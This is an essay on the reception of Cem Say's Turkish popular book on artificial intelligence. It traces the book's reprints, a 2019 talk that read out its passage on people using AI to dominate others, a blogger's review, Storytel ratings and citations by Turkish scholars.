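Citations of the book differ in title, publisher and year. Yeşilkaya spells out the number in the publisher's name, Yedi Renk, and gives the year as 2019. Acar shortens the title to *Yapay Zekâ*, names the *Bilim ve Gelecek* book list instead of the publisher, and gives the year as 2018. A search for the full title would miss Acar's citation, and perhaps others like it.

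The library of Hacettepe University in Ankara lists Nalan Mahsereci beside Say without specifying Mahsereci's role. The government library's entry has a credit for preparing the book for publication, so Mahsereci was probably the editor and not a co-author.

### What a ninth printing shows

*Baskı* usually means a print run rather than a revised edition, although the English version of the government catalogue lists "9. baskı" under "Edition". A new run normally repeats the old text, perhaps with a few misprints corrected. The 2019 printing, which Yeşilkaya cited three years later, therefore most likely contains Say's judgements of 2018.

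The book went through eight reprints in less than two years, an average of more than one every three months. Publishers reprint when they are running out of copies and expect to sell more, so demand lasted beyond the first few weeks.

Any estimate of the book's sales depends on the size of each print run. Another popular Turkish book on AI, Remzi Kitabevi's *Merhaba Yapay Zeka Ben İnsan* ("Hello Artificial Intelligence, I'm Human"), had a first printing of 2,000 copies in November 2023. If 7 Renk also printed 2,000 copies each time, it had printed 18,000 by the ninth run and had presumably sold most of the first 16,000. If each run was 1,000 copies, both figures would be half as large.

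Frequent reprinting can be a sign of small print runs. A book printed 1,000 copies at a time reaches its ninth printing after about 8,000 sales, while a book with a first printing of 20,000 can sell 16,000 copies without being reprinted. A ninth printing is good evidence of repeated demand, but it is not a reliable way to compare Say's sales with another author's.

A search found no printing later than the ninth and no print-run figures. Sales may have continued after 2019 without any sign in library catalogues, because a library catalogues the copy it has and has no reason to change the entry when the publisher prints more.

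### The talk of January 2019

The fullest record of anyone using the book in public is the speech that opened a talk on 26 January 2019. The Chamber of Computer Engineers and *Bilim ve Gelecek* held the talk, and Say signed copies afterwards. It was part of Justice and Democracy Week, which Turkish organisations have marked every January since 1993 to commemorate murdered journalists and intellectuals. Ulusaler, who gave the speech, named Uğur Mumcu and Hrant Dink among them and said that courts were still trying and jailing journalists, including Ulusaler's own father, for what they thought and wrote.

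Someone reading Question 44 at home might take its passage on people crushing people as a forecast, but the people in that room already knew what it described, apart from the new tools.

Several of Ulusaler's questions for the evening were about who would be able to check AI systems. One, taken from a June 2018 BBC report, was whether we can trust AI if we do not know how it works. Ulusaler also asked whether the public and civil society could build a wide network of oversight, with program code open for anyone to inspect, and whether AI would concentrate power further. Another question was whether AI would have a conscience, which Ulusaler illustrated with the saying that the hard part is not making a decision but living with it afterwards. This question presumably belonged in a talk about justice because a system that helps decide whom to arrest does not have to live with the decision.

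Ulusaler cited Say's book directly after a claim by Vyacheslav Polonski, a researcher at Oxford, that AI was powerfully taking over democracy. That claim, at least as Ulusaler phrased it, treats AI itself as the one taking over, whereas Say describes people doing so with AI as their tool. Say's version is much more useful to a speaker who wants the audience to act, since citizens know some ways of opposing other people.

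An earlier remark in the speech helps to explain its closing call to put fear aside. Ulusaler quoted a saying that people shrink as their fear grows, and asked how afraid someone would become if the state watched them everywhere, as with China's "citizen score". The fear is therefore mostly of the authorities rather than of robots. Surveillance works partly by making people too frightened to speak, so on this reading, refusing to be afraid is a small act of resistance.

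Ulusaler also replaced Say's reference to exploitation with "our freedoms" in the closing line. Freedom suits a week devoted largely to the press, but the change removes the economic half of Say's sentence.

The warmth of the occasion is weak evidence of the book's quality, since one of the two hosts was the magazine whose book list includes it, and Ulusaler introduced Say as "our dear teacher". The choice of passage is more informative, because an engineers' chamber picked three sentences on politics from a book largely about the history and abilities of computers.

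### A reader's review

The only reader's review found is a short post from June 2023 by Nilüfer Şen, an art historian and meteorological engineer, on a personal blog in English and Turkish. Şen told newcomers not to worry, because Say explains the subject from the basics. Şen thought the examples and the scientists' life stories made the book especially valuable, and recommended it to students of the history of science and technology. Şen also hoped for foreign editions and would have liked to translate the English one.

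Şen treats the book as a history of computing and does not mention Say's views on the dangers of AI. Şen also does not mention ChatGPT, which had been available for about half a year by then, or ask whether a book from 2018 was out of date. Perhaps that question matters less for a history than for a forecast. Say's account of Turing's life was as good in 2023 as when he wrote it, even if his estimate of how far off human-level machines were had become outdated.

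Şen's praise does not seem to come from general enthusiasm for AI. In another post, Şen, who has worked in writing since 2003, urges authors and translators to use some common sense about producing text with AI. Şen argues that AI-generated text is recognizable within a few sentences and that no tool can yet give it an authentic style or character.

The review is favourable but provides little evidence about the book. It contains no criticism and does not discuss any of Say's fifty answers in enough detail to show whether his reasons convinced the reviewer. It does support the modest claim that someone trained outside computer science could follow and enjoy the book.

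No negative comments on the book turned up, and so no replies from Say to any. This doesn't show that everyone liked it, because most of the available opinions come from people who had a reason to choose the book, such as the organisers of a signing or a blogger recommending it. Readers who gave up because they found it too hard or too easy would probably have written nothing.

### An average without a count

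Ratings could in principle include those silent readers. In May 2026, Say's book had a rating of 4.2 on *Yapay Zeka*, a list of AI titles on the audiobook and e-book subscription service Storytel. The list does not show how many ratings any title received.

Say's book averaged 4.2, about the same as most rated books on the list. Of the list's sixteen Turkish-language titles, nine had a higher average than Say's and four had a lower one. Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus* had 4.6 and Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* had 4.5, both in Turkish translation. The closest match in subject is probably Anooshirvan Miandji's short introduction to the history and philosophy of AI, which had 3.6.

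Without the number of ratings behind each average, we can't tell whether these gaps are due to chance. If individual ratings typically lie about one star from the average, an average of *n* ratings is uncertain by roughly 2/√*n* stars, which is 0.6 for ten ratings and 0.06 for a thousand. Even the gap between Say and Miandji could easily be chance with ten ratings each, but with a thousand each it would be a real difference in what Storytel's users thought. Because Storytel is an audiobook service, those users may also be judging the narrator.

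An average rating doesn't show which of the fifty answers readers argued about, or whether many readers agreed with Say about oppression and uprisings. Readers' comments might, but searches turned up no page for the book on Goodreads or on 1000Kitap, a Turkish site where readers rate and discuss books. The searches may have missed existing pages.

### What scholars use it for

A search found no scholarly reviews of the book. Academics do cite it, but mostly from outside computer science. Acar cited it in a tax journal, and Yeşilkaya, who teaches in Şırnak University's theology faculty, cited it in another theology faculty's journal. This is not surprising, since computer scientists writing about Turing or neural networks will usually cite the original research, while philosophers and writers on taxation may prefer a reliable summary in Turkish.

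Acar could have cited almost any history of AI for Turing's standing as its founder. Acar needed Say for the answer about robots in love, because the claim is controversial and Say's name gives it some weight, but the article does not examine the case for it.

Acar's conclusion is close to Question 44, though it does not cite Say. Acar writes that, given population growth and environmental problems, irrational arrangements in economics, politics and law seem a more serious problem than the chance of intelligent robots taking over the world and destroying humanity. Like Say, Acar thinks people should worry about human institutions before robot uprisings. But Acar worries that those institutions are irrational, while Say worries that people will use AI to dominate others, which even a rational society could do. Acar may have taken the general idea from the book or reached it independently,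 since many writers on AI have said something similar.

Yeşilkaya uses the book less heavily, citing it in the footnote on thinking machines alongside a 2013 book by A. Aydın and a 1998 essay by Güven Güzeldere. The citation directs readers to a discussion of the topic and does not imply that Yeşilkaya accepts any of Say's answers. The article's stated aim is to draw attention to philosophy's role in keeping the power of AI from getting out of control. Question 44 is relevant to that aim, but the footnote cites the book for a different purpose.

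İşgüzar's essay on trust in AI makes the most use of the book, but mainly for examples and estimates to support İşgüzar's own argument. These include the driverless car that missed the pedestrians and an estimate of how far off human-level machines are. Three writers are too few to show how Turkish scholars in general regard the book, but these three use it as an accessible source on the history of AI and on what machines can do. The political passage that Ulusaler read out to a general audience seems to have received little academic attention.

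Evidence of classroom use is weaker still. In October 2024, Hacettepe University's catalogue showed a single copy of the 2018 edition, at its Beytepe library, which would not be enough for a whole class unless the students bought their own. No course reading list was found that includes the book, and Şen's advice to students is a reader's recommendation, not a teacher's syllabus. Say's later textbook, *Yapay Zekâya Giriş*, is also a more obvious choice for schools. According to Boğaziçi University, it gives a grounding in the mathematical and biological ideas behind AI methods. A report that a Turkish class is "using Cem Say's book on AI" could easily refer to that textbook.
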